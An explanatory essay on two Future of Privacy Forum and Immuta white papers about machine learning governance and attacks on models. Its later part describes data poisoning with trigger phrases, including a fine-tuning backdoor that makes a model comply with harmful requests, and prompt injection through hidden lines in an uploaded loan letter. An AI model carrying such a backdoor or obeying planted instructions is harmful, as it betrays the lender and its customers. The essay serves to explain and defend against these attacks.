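# The Future of Privacy Forum and Immuta reports on machine learning risk: "Beyond Explainability" (2018) and "Warning Signs" (2019)

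## Who wrote the two reports, for whom, and why?

"Beyond Explainability" and "Warning Signs" are short white papers about the risks organisations take on when they use machine learning. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a privacy nonprofit in Washington, and Immuta, a data governance company in Maryland, published the first in June 2018 and the second in September 2019. The first is a guide to managing models whose workings nobody can fully explain, and it draws heavily on banking practice. The second covers attacks that extract private data from a model or tamper with what it does. Both papers offer advice with no legal force.

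### Models, training data and black boxes

A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To detect fraud, for example, a bank collects past transactions and marks the ones that turned out to be fraudulent. These transactions are the training data. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the marks. The finished model consists of the adjusted numbers and the arithmetic that combines them, and the bank can run it on new payments. Some models then stay fixed, while others keep training on live data. Burt, Shirrell and colleagues call this distinction crucial in *Beyond Explainability*.

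Nobody wrote the rule down, so nobody can look it up. This hardly matters with a simple model, because an analyst can see how much weight each input carries, but a neural network is harder to interpret. In *Is there a right to explanation for machine learning in the GDPR?*, an article for the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, Andrew Burt of Immuta quotes a description of a network's reasoning as embedded in thousands of simulated neurons, in dozens or even hundreds of connected layers. An engineer can print every number in such a network and still not know why it turned down a particular loan applicant.

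Practitioners call a model like that a black box. Explainability is the degree to which people can say why a model's inputs led to its output. Burt and colleagues point out that developers often determine that degree when they choose a type of model.

### Why lawyers were worried in mid-2018

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018, a month before the first paper came out. It applied to American companies that handled Europeans' data, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was greater. That day, Meyer (2018), in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem*, reported that Lilian Edwards, a law professor at the University of Strathclyde, thought the law and machine learning were very hard to reconcile. Companies had to be able to explain the logic of automated decisions about people. Edwards argued that people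 cannot see how a machine learning system reaches a decision, because it does not work from written rules.

Scholars disagreed about how much explanation the GDPR required. Articles 13 to 15 give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, which is not binding, also mentions an explanation of an individual decision after it is made. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, held that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, feared that the search for such a right was at best a distraction. They saw more promise in other parts of the law, such as the right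 to erasure and mandatory impact assessments.

Burt took a middle position in *How will the GDPR impact machine learning?* (2018), which the technology publisher O'Reilly ran nine days before the law took effect. Burt read Article 22 as banning significant decisions without a human in the loop by default, with three wide exceptions: contractual necessity, authorisation by another law, and explicit consent. Most uses of machine learning could therefore go ahead, with a compliance burden. Burt thought regulators would probably want people to get some basic information about a model, but would not insist on a full account of its inner workings. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Managing risk in machine learning models*, Immuta's chief technology officer, Steven Touw, said more bluntly that people were "kind of overreacting", since nobody would have to explain every neuron in a network.

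The courts have since required more than the general information Burt expected. In a case about an Austrian whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract because of an automated credit score, the person was entitled to an explanation of the individual decision, clear enough to understand and challenge it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Burt was right about the inner workings, though. The scoring company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over its algorithm, as the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF notes in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. Company lawyers in June 2018 had none of this to rely on, and very little other guidance on a new law that carried large fines.

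### The two organisations

FPF began in 2008 with two people, its founder Christopher Wolf and its chief executive Jules Polonetsky. According to Hulefeld (2019), in *Future of Privacy Forum celebrates a milestone*, Wolf wanted a "middle of the road, centrist organization". Polonetsky saw trade groups on one side of the privacy debate, consumer advocates on the other, and hardly anywhere for the two to work out practical agreements. By April 2019 FPF had more than 175 member companies, over 40 leading academics and about 30 staff and fellows, according to Polonetsky (2019), in *2019 Annual Meeting Organizational Update*. Its revenue was $4.83 million in 2018, and it expected 69% of its 2019 revenue to come from corporate support. Artificial intelligence was one of its 14 focus areas, alongside subjects like connected cars and student data. Companies therefore paid for most of the work of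 an organisation that also advised them on privacy, which is relevant when its papers lean towards what companies can practicably do.

Immuta had a more direct interest. The company was founded in 2014 and was still small. Its chief executive, Matthew Carroll, said it had "going on 37 people" in *Data management, regulation, the future of AI*, an episode of the Practical AI podcast recorded shortly before the first paper appeared. Its software connected to a customer's data wherever it was stored, let lawyers set rules on that data, and enforced the rules whenever a data scientist ran a query. Customers included insurers, US intelligence agencies and banks such as Barclays, according to BigDATAwire's *Immuta Cashes In on Data Privacy Scramble* (2018). That article covered a $20 million funding round. Immuta announced the round on 20 June 2018, six days before "Beyond Explainability" appeared,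 and linked the funding to the new European rules.

Carroll said Immuta's software was meant to bring together data owners, data scientists, and governance and legal teams, and all three groups are among the five roles that the 2018 paper assigns to the people around a model. On its download page, *Can Enterprises Govern Machine Learning at Scale?*, Immuta argued that approaches centred on explaining how models work were "currently preventing the adoption" of machine learning. This was also a sales argument, since a vendor of data software gains when companies adopt more machine learning. Still, the recommendations name no Immuta product, and a company could follow all of them without buying anything from Immuta.

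### "Beyond Explainability", June 2018

Four people wrote "Beyond Explainability," and three of them had ties to Immuta. Andrew Burt was its chief privacy officer and legal engineer, and had earlier worked for the FBI's Cyber Division. He describes a legal engineer as a lawyer who writes code instead of memos, so that software applies the legal rules. Stuart Shirrell was also a legal engineer at Immuta. Xiangnong (George) Wang, a law student at Yale, was the 2018 Immuta Scholar. Brenda Leong, FPF's senior counsel and director of strategy, was the only author from the nonprofit.

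The paper has 12 numbered pages, including six of main text and a one-page checklist. It opens with the question "How can we govern a technology its creators can't fully explain?" Burt and colleagues reply with a template for creating, deploying and maintaining models. They believed that no commonly agreed framework for the risks existed. In its press release, the Future of Privacy Forum (2018) went further and announced a "first-ever" framework. That overstates the novelty, because Burt and colleagues carried existing rules for banks over to machine learning in other industries. They credit those rules, above all SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk.

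"Beyond Explainability" is addressed to lawyers, compliance staff, data scientists and engineers, and the press release added business executives. The mixture was deliberate. Summarizing the paper in the interview with O'Reilly, Burt said that lawyers and privacy staff "live in one world" and data scientists in another, with competing objectives, and that the two groups needed a shared process and some shared terminology. On Practical AI, he said that in a typical project a data scientist asks for the data, experiments with it alone, and later reports what is possible. He said this works once or twice but does not scale, because nobody else knows what the data scientist did or why. Burt wanted lawyers involved from the start to name the outcomes a project had to avoid. Carroll, who had seen the same problem as a vendor, found that the groups treated each other as opponents and that everything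 took many meetings.

All of this comes from two people whose company sold a remedy for the problem. Their account is plausible, but neither of them offered any measurement of how common the gap was or what it cost.

#### What changed between the draft and the final text

FPF has an advisory board of privacy officers, academics and others, who give input but don't necessarily endorse its positions. The board's draft of *Beyond Explainability*, by Burt, Leong and colleagues, dates from May 2018. It is similar enough to the final version that the differences are easy to see.

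The most important change concerns materiality, which means how much a model's deployment matters to the organisation, its users and others, and therefore how strict the review should be. The draft mentions materiality only in a footnote, as one of the things to document when choosing a model. The footnote's examples are film recommendations, where a company can tolerate unknown risks, and criminal sentencing guidelines, where it cannot. In the final version, materiality is discussed in the main text, every group of reviewers is expected to consider it, and it covers effects on individuals and third parties as well as on the company and its users. The final version also uses medicine instead of sentencing as its high-stakes example.

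Under a new passage, organisations should apply all the recommendations in proportion to risk. The depth and frequency of review should depend on factors such as the model's intended use, its effect on individual rights and the quality of its training data. The draft had applied this principle only to the periodic audits. Without the general advice, a company following the paper literally would have put a film recommender through much the same development and approval steps as a diagnostic tool, and most companies would probably have given up on the recommendations.

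The passage on bias changed less. In the draft it began with "Most data are biased." The final text drops that sentence but keeps the advice that followed it, that removing bias from a model is not always practical, but measuring it is, and reducing it sometimes is too. On the podcast, Burt made the stronger claim that all data sets are biased.

The final text also replaces the draft's description of lawyers and data scientists as "two, very distinct, cultures" with "distinct organizational perspectives" and a longer list of readers. Only the final version names the GDPR, in two endnotes, one of which suggests that people affected by especially important decisions should be able to object or get a baseline explanation. The main text no longer recommends restricting access to a model's decisions so that other systems do not start relying on them unnoticed. The final paper does not explain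 these changes.

#### Limits the authors concede

In an endnote added to the final version, the authors acknowledge two gaps. The recommendations do not distinguish between private companies and public bodies, whose needs may differ, and the authors refer readers to work by the AI Now Institute, a research group, for advice on public agencies. The recommendations also do not distinguish between large organisations with in-house teams and smaller ones that hire contractors, although the authors accept that size "almost certainly" affects how much of the advice is feasible.

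The second gap causes more difficulty in practice. The scheme requires data scientists to build a model, other data scientists to check it, legal staff to review it, and further audits at least every six months. A bank already employs such people, but a firm of 37 people, Immuta's size at the time, would struggle to find reviewers who had not worked on the model.

### "Warning Signs", September 2019

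"Warning Signs" came out on 20 September 2019 and is shorter than the first paper, at nine numbered pages, the last three of which are endnotes. Burt and Leong wrote again, this time with Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, Immuta's senior privacy counsel and legal engineer, and Patrick Hall, senior director for data science products at the machine learning company H2O.ai. Hall was the only one of the six people who worked on the two papers with a job title in data science, which is a little odd for a project meant to bring lawyers and data scientists together. The 2018 paper did draw on his earlier writing about how to interpret models.

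*Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019) opens with a narrower question: "Can we adequately protect the privacy and security of data used in machine learning?" The authors observe that ordinary software has long-standing principles for privacy and security, but the data behind machine learning has no widely accepted equivalent. They aim to supply the beginnings of one, raise awareness, and suggest practical ways to reduce harm. They write for everyone from the most technical data scientists to the most legally expert privacy staff. Adoption is again part of the motive. They warn that machine learning will meet serious resistance without better protection, and cite San Francisco's ban on facial recognition as an example.

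*Warning Signs* builds on the analysis in *Beyond Explainability*, as the FPF press release *New White Paper Explores Privacy and Security Risk to Machine Learning Systems* (2019) noted. The conference listing for O'Reilly's *War stories from the front lines of ML* misleadingly called the 2019 paper "a new version" of the 2018 one, but the two cover different ground. *Beyond Explainability* is about models that go wrong through poor data, neglect or bad design, and it has almost nothing on deliberate attack. In *Warning Signs*, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues leave explainability and the procedures for monitoring a model, including who should check it and when, to the earlier paper. Near the end, they repeat its warning that nobody can ever certify a model as free from risk.

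Burt's view of the danger seems to have shifted between 2018 and 2019. In the O'Reilly article of May 2018, Burt judged it "pretty unlikely" that anyone would recover training data from a finished model, because researchers had managed it only in academic settings far from everyday business. Sixteen months later, Burt co-wrote "Warning Signs", which focuses on that possibility. The two positions don't completely conflict, because "Warning Signs" presents such attacks as signs of trouble to come, and much of its evidence is still academic. But it asks companies to prepare for something Burt had recently treated as an edge case.

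The authors also limit their analysis to malicious outsiders, noting in an endnote that insiders who misuse data or models can cause privacy and security problems too. The analysis therefore excludes an employee who copies the training data or a contractor who misuses a legitimate login. In another endnote, the authors add that the older risks of ordinary software still apply to machine learning, but the paper does not cover them.

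## How does "Beyond Explainability" propose to manage a model nobody can fully explain?

People who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still write down what it is for, check the data it receives, measure its results and switch it off. Burt and colleagues base their procedure on these steps, and divide the work among several groups so that nobody makes the final decision about their own model. An invented lender that wants a model to approve or refuse loan applications illustrates how the steps work together.

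### Objectives, roles and lines of defense

A project starts with a document in which the team records its objectives and assumptions, the outcomes it wants, the outcomes it has to avoid, and the people or systems that will rely on the results. At the lender, data scientists might write that the model should predict defaults better than the current scorecard. The lawyers might add that it must not turn down one racial group more often than another without good reason. The lawyers' addition matters later because data scientists can only test for a harm if somebody has told them to look for it.

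Burt and colleagues then name five roles. Data owners look after the data, and data scientists build and maintain the model. Domain experts, such as loan officers at a lender, know the problem the model is meant to solve. Validators check the technical work, and governance personnel check the legal risk.

"Beyond Explainability" proposes three lines of defense. In the first, data owners and data scientists build, test and document the model. In the second, validators and legal staff review the data, documentation, assumptions and methods. A third group reviews the model at least every six months to see whether the original assumptions still hold.

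Some organisations also have a committee that approves each model before launch. "Beyond Explainability" says such committees help but can get in the way of "efficient and scalable production", and it found no clear standard for how they should work. It proposes instead that executives design the review process, assign responsibilities, and revisit the process in periodic audits, while the three lines handle the individual models. This makes more sense for a company with hundreds of mostly minor models than for a hospital using a diagnostic tool, where executives might first hear of a serious problem at an audit months after launch. The report makes no explicit exception for such cases, although its general rule that review should grow stricter with risk would allow one.

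### Checking the data that goes in

Burt and colleagues consider nothing in risk management more important than understanding a model's data. They want the team to document the model's data requirements, such as how fresh the data must be and which features (input variables) the model uses. The team should also record which other systems supply the data, where and why it contains personal information, and how that information is protected. Reviewers then rate the data on qualities such as completeness, accuracy and provenance, often as red, amber or green.

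"Beyond Explainability" also recommends that engineers keep the model separate from the software around it, so that they can test or change one part without disturbing the rest. It calls the complexity that otherwise builds up one of the greatest sources of risk in machine learning.

After launch, the main concern is data drift, a growing difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. To detect it, the team keeps a statistical summary of the training data and compares new data against it. Suppose 5% of the applicants in the lender's training data were self-employed, and an advertising campaign raises their share of new applicants to 30%. The model hasn't changed, but it is now used on many self-employed applicants, who were rare in its training data. The team can see this shift by comparing the data, even if nobody understands how the model reaches its decisions.

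Another technique is to leave out one feature at a time and see how the model performs without it. If performance drops sharply, the team should monitor that feature more closely. If performance barely changes, the model may not need the feature, which is useful to know when the feature is personal data.

"Beyond Explainability" recommends that alerts about drift go to the data owner and the first-line data scientists. The organisation should keep every alert so that later reviewers can check how people responded. Somebody has to judge whether each change in the model's behaviour is a problem or an improvement.

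### Checking what comes out

The team should keep a similar statistical record of the model's outputs and compare them with a baseline from training. It should also look for feedback loops, in which a model's actions influence the data it later learns from. For example, the lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but never whether the people it refused would have done so. If the model is retrained on the approved loans, the lender has little chance to discover that the model was wrong about the applicants it refused.

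"Beyond Explainability" covers bias in the most detail. Burt and colleagues recommend a perturbation test, in which data scientists alter a sensitive feature in the input and see whether the output changes. They also recommend looking for proxies, features that stand in for a sensitive one, such as zip codes.

The invented lender shows why it needs both. Its model receives each applicant's postcode but not their race. It approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 30% of those from the south, whatever their race. Most of group A live in the north and most of group B in the south.

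| | Applicants from the north | Approved | Applicants from the south | Approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,000 people) | 750 | 525 | 250 | 75 | 600 (60%) |
| Group B (1,000 people) | 300 | 210 | 700 | 210 | 420 (42%) |

The model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, even though race is not one of its inputs. A validator who changed the race on an application and ran it again would get the same answer every time, and could truthfully report that the model does not use race.

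Changing the postcode alters the result, but this shows only that the model uses postcodes. Searching for proxies also involves checking whether postcode correlates with race among the applicants. For that, the lender needs to know the applicants' race or have a decent estimate of it.

"Beyond Explainability" suggests checking a model's outputs against public information, for example from a national statistics office. Organisations that cannot do this may need to restrict sensitive data such as race or gender, according to the report, and should analyse the outputs for proxies. But if the lender takes "restrict" to mean "never collect", its validators cannot draw up the table above. They can see that 1,020 of 2,000 applicants were approved, a rate of 51%, but not whether the rate differs between groups. The restriction would also apply in exactly those cases where no public data can replace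 the missing information. A better arrangement is to keep race out of the model and away from its developers, but let a few testers use it under strict access controls. The report's wording allows for this but doesn't spell it out.

The gap alone doesn't show that the model is unfair, because postcodes may help predict who repays. The lender could retrain the model without them and measure how much accuracy falls and the gap narrows. If accuracy hardly falls, there is little reason to keep postcodes. In an endnote, "Beyond Explainability" points out that banks have long used disparate impact analysis, which looks for harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. Comparing 60% with 42% is the first step in such an analysis.

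### Withdrawing a model, and the checklist

Every member of all three lines should know how to take the model out of service, what would replace it, and what the switch would mean in the short and medium term. Burt and colleagues want this plan in the documentation from the start. If a company withdraws a model, it should promptly tell users why, what they will get instead and how it is fixing the problem. Good records also make it easier to go back to an earlier version. The lender's simplest fallback is its old scorecard, if that has been kept in working order.

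Many banks apparently don't follow this advice. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, covered a Wolters Kluwer study in which most banks were unprepared to stop a failing AI model or report the failure. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it has a commercial interest in finding them unprepared.

The paper ends with a checklist of 38 questions, 18 for the first line and 10 each for the second and third. For example, the first line must consider whether it could recreate the training data and replicate the model both as it is now and as it was at launch. The second must know how it will hear about changes made after validation. The last question for the third line is whether it has enough authority to pull a risky model from production.

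The checklist is weaker than the text before it, though, because none of its 38 questions mentions bias, data drift or feedback loops. A team that used only the checklist could answer every question and never run the tests that would expose the lender's problem. It is best used as a starting guide, which is how "Beyond Explainability" describes it.

### Are the reviewers independent enough?

The three lines of defense in "Beyond Explainability" combine a principle from bank regulators with a structure from auditors. In the main text, Burt and colleagues write that SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance, inspired the lines. They clearly take from it "effective challenge", the principle that people other than the developers should examine a model critically throughout its life. In an endnote, they describe the three lines as a common framework in auditing and cite a 2013 position paper by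 the Institute of Internal Auditors. The Federal Reserve's letter introducing SR 11-7 instead divided the subject by activity, into developing and using models, validating them, and governing the whole process.

In the auditors' scheme, operational managers form the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal audit the third. "Beyond Explainability" does not say who staffs the third line. It also lists five roles but assigns only four of them to lines, leaving out domain experts. An endnote recommends mixing job functions within every line, so perhaps domain experts belong in all three. A domain expert who isn't assigned to a line, such as a loan officer, may not see the model until it starts refusing good customers.

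Burt and colleagues consider it critical that validators, who form the second line, also build models on other projects, because this spreads expertise around the organisation. They worry about "expertise territorialism", in which specialists neglect whatever lies outside their own field. But they also quote SR 11-7, under which validators should generally have no responsibility for a model's development or use, and no stake in whether it is judged valid. A colleague from another project meets the first condition but may well fail the second. If two data scientists validate each other's models, each has a reason to be lenient. They probably also report to the same manager, and because they learned the same methods, they may overlook the same mistakes.

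Still, "Beyond Explainability" has a good reason for using peers in the second line. A validator who never builds anything gradually loses the skill to notice what is wrong, and an independent reviewer who doesn't understand the model offers little protection. Using peers therefore seems reasonable, as long as the third line comes from somewhere else. The report's more serious flaw is that it doesn't say who should fill that third line. If the same data scientists fill it, every technical check on the lender's model comes from one group of colleagues. Internal auditors could prevent this at a large company, and an outside reviewer could at a small one.

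### What replaced SR 11-7

The bank guidance that the paper draws on is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

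SR 11-7 was also formally only guidance, but banks had come to treat it as stricter than that. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, reports that recent OCC commentary and industry feedback indicated the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

The Federal Reserve keeps effective challenge but now defines it more loosely, as critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. The old text, as Orrick notes, went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank is organised. A bank that used peer validators, as "Beyond Explainability" proposes,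 would find that easier to defend now than in 2018.

The new guidance is clearer than the 2018 paper on two points. Where a bank uses internal audit, the Federal Reserve expects the auditors to judge whether model risk management works as a whole, without repeating the validators' tests, which would be a sensible job for the third line. The guidance also treats comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as a core part of validation, whereas the 2018 paper relies mostly on comparisons with training. The difference would matter to the lender in a recession, when applicants might look the same on paper and the model might approve as many as before, but far more of them might fail to repay.

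The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because both are new and changing fast. Other AI models remain covered, including those that score loan applications. In a 2026 American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the writer agreed that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for large language models but objected to removing it without a substitute. The writer argued that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with a named owner, whereas AI agents pass their results to one another and can spread a mistake through a whole process. "Beyond Explainability" has much the same limitation. It mentions feedback loops between models and recommends an inventory of all models, but its procedure is for one model at a time.

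The regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future" in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. The request does not appear on the OCC's (2026) list of bulletins issued by 2 December. The list does include a framework for bank examiners, dated 4 November, on "Super Intelligence", the OCC's (2026) new term for artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no requirements for banks.

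The examiners' framework has much in common with the 2018 advice. Before deployment, a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, and when to suspend it. Controls can be stricter where failure would have worse consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Burt and colleagues apply the same logic in their advice on materiality.

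### Does explainability cost accuracy?

These checks would matter less if organisations chose models they could understand. Burt and colleagues say that accuracy and explainability often conflict, so a company may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. They want any loss of explainability to be a deliberate, documented decision, not the result of maximising accuracy by reflex. They also suggest splitting a task among several models, using opaque ones where accuracy matters most and explainable ones elsewhere.

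In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected the general claim, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when data comes in tables with meaningful columns. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. Rudin also distrusted explanations that a second program produces after the fact, arguing that if one matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original.

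In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give arguments for both sides of this continuing dispute. They accept that today's successful models often owe their unprecedented performance to internal workings that nobody can read, while earlier rule-based systems were readable but limited. This supports the idea of a trade-off between performance and readability, at least for tasks such as recognising images or handling language. But they also agree with Rudin that after-the-fact explanations are often unfaithful to the model. They cite an analysis by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave shallow and inadequate explanations. They would rather have experts verify a model's outputs, or developers build models that are readable from the start.

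None of this measures how much accuracy a readable model would lose on the lender's own loans. Hoffman's systems are several years old, and the analysis concerns the quality of explanations, not the accuracy of models. The lender can find out by training a readable model and an opaque one on the same past applications and comparing their accuracy on loans left out of the training data. Burt and colleagues come close to recommending this, since they want the team to record which alternatives it considered and the data behind its choice. But a team could satisfy them by writing that it had accepted a trade-off without checking that there was one. Rudin's argument is strong enough that a lender building a model on income, debts and payment history should start with a readable one, and use an opaque one only if the gain in accuracy justifies it.

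Even with a readable model, the lender would need most of the procedure, because the model would show the weight it gives each postcode but not who lives there.

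## What attacks does "Warning Signs" describe, and do its defences work?

The lender's procedure can catch a model that goes wrong by accident, but it offers little protection against an outsider who wants to find out whose loans the lender used as training data, or to get a bad application approved. In "Warning Signs", Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues argue that such an outsider may not have to break into anything, because a model can retain traces of its training data long after training, and people can manipulate it without touching its source code. Privacy and security teams used to start by keeping strangers out of the database and the network, on the assumption that most other harms required that access.

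"Warning Signs" qualifies this claim in its endnotes. It says that access still matters but "means something different" in machine learning, and that every attack it describes except poisoning requires access to the model's output. An attacker might work from the decisions that the lender's website gives to anyone who applies, without ever seeing the lender's database.

"Warning Signs" describes five attacks. Three cause informational harm, the unintended leakage of information through a model. The other two, poisoning and evasion, cause behavioral harm, the manipulation of what a model does or predicts.

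### Attacks that extract information

**Membership inference** is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training adjusts a model to do well on its examples, so the model is often slightly more accurate or confident on those than on new ones. An attacker who already has somebody's record can look for this difference. This matters when membership is secret. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who finds that someone's record was in the training data learns that they have the disease. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues thought the attack took much less skill than people assumed.

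Membership inference is harder in some cases against large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), the attack has had limited success against pre-training data, the general collection a model learns from first. It works much better on fine-tuning data, the smaller set a company uses to adapt a model, and very well on examples in the prompt. One reason pre-training data is harder to attack is that larger models are trained with fewer passes over more data, which leaves a weaker trace of each example, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Another is that a text that was never in the training data may overlap heavily with one that was, which blurs the idea of membership, according to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026).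 A lender that fine-tunes a chatbot on its customers' letters therefore faces a greater risk from the attack than the company that pre-trained the chatbot.

Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues define **model inversion** as using a model's outputs to recreate "the actual data" behind it. In the best-known example they give, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart attacked a facial recognition model that returned a confidence score for each person it could identify. They assumed an attacker with only a name and access to the model. They repeatedly altered an image to raise the score for that name until the image resembled the person.

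The image was not a photograph from the training data, however. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that the attack recovers representatives of a class and cannot directly reconstruct training data. In facial recognition each class is one person, so a typical image of the class violates privacy by showing what that person looks like. Against a model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, the same attack would produce only a generic image of a cat or dog. Later researchers did recover real training examples from some classifiers, but they needed the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) or knowledge of all the other training examples.

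Language models sometimes do reproduce actual training data, through a kind of attack that "Warning Signs" does not list. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract fourteen books from four commercial models. In most cases, the attempts produced near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, but the output often then diverged from the book. The paper cautions against generalising about memorisation from fourteen books. A published book also probably appears in the training data many times, in copies and quotations, whereas a private letter may appear only once. The letter should therefore be harder to extract, but that is not a reliable protection.

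In **model extraction**, an attacker uses a model's outputs to recreate it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Amazon and BigML, two services that trained models for customers and answered queries with them. The researchers attacked models trained in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's. The services returned a precise confidence score with every prediction, which made the simplest models easy to copy. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, so each score gives the attacker one equation, and copying a model with 20 weights and a constant takes about 21 queries. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a BigML decision tree took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

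Complex models are harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work which found that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even a functionally equivalent copy can take a prohibitive amount of computation to build.

The current dispute over copying concerns distillation, which means training a less capable model on a larger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation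 is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but object to how these companies used it. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral method that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

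A distiller builds a different model, perhaps of a different size and design, that imitates some of what the original does. Somebody who recovers the original's parameters has the model itself and can study it at leisure to prepare other attacks. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues call extraction an inherent privacy vulnerability because models retain representations of their training data. This reasoning applies fairly directly to recovered parameters. It applies less clearly to distillation, where private data would have to pass through the original's answers to reach the new model.

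### Attacks that change a model's behaviour

**Poisoning** means planting malicious examples in the training data. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues suggest an attacker might use it to get an artificially low insurance premium or to make a model discriminate against a group. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list a few cases. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it within 24 hours, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from new data, so attackers could poison them after launch.

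Language models learn from the public web, where anybody can publish, and an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 260 billion. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which is impractical for a large model. Even 0.1% would have been some 600 times as much as the 250 documents.

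Gibberish output is of little use to an attacker, and the largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones. In a separate test, a planted behaviour, switching from English to German, slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean data. But when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

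**Evasion** attacks change a model's input rather than its training data. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. The stickers, which resembled graffiti, fooled the classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

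Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues infer that such an attack could cause traffic violations by autonomous vehicles, but the experiment does not show this. It left out detectors, the software that has to find a sign in the scene before it can be classified. Eykholt and colleagues also built the classifiers themselves and had full access to them, which makes the experiment an awkward example for a paper about attacks that need no direct access. They argue, though, that an attacker could first approximate a car's model through extraction.

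For language models, the closest equivalent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. A loan applicant might upload a letter with an invisible line telling the lender's AI assistant to recommend approval. Another applicant might use a hidden line to tell the assistant to reveal a different customer's file. The first would be a behavioral harm and the second an informational one, so the same technique can cause both kinds of harm that "Warning Signs" distinguishes.

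Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive and generative AI separately, and classify attacks mainly by whether they compromise a system's availability, its integrity or somebody's privacy. For generative AI, they add a category for misuse, where people get around limits on what a model may produce. Informational harm in "Warning Signs" corresponds roughly to their privacy category, and behavioral harm to integrity. Besides prompt injection, the main additions since 2019 are attacks that make a system unusable, tampering by suppliers, and property inference, which uncovers facts about a whole training set, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive trait.

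### Harm to people outside the training data

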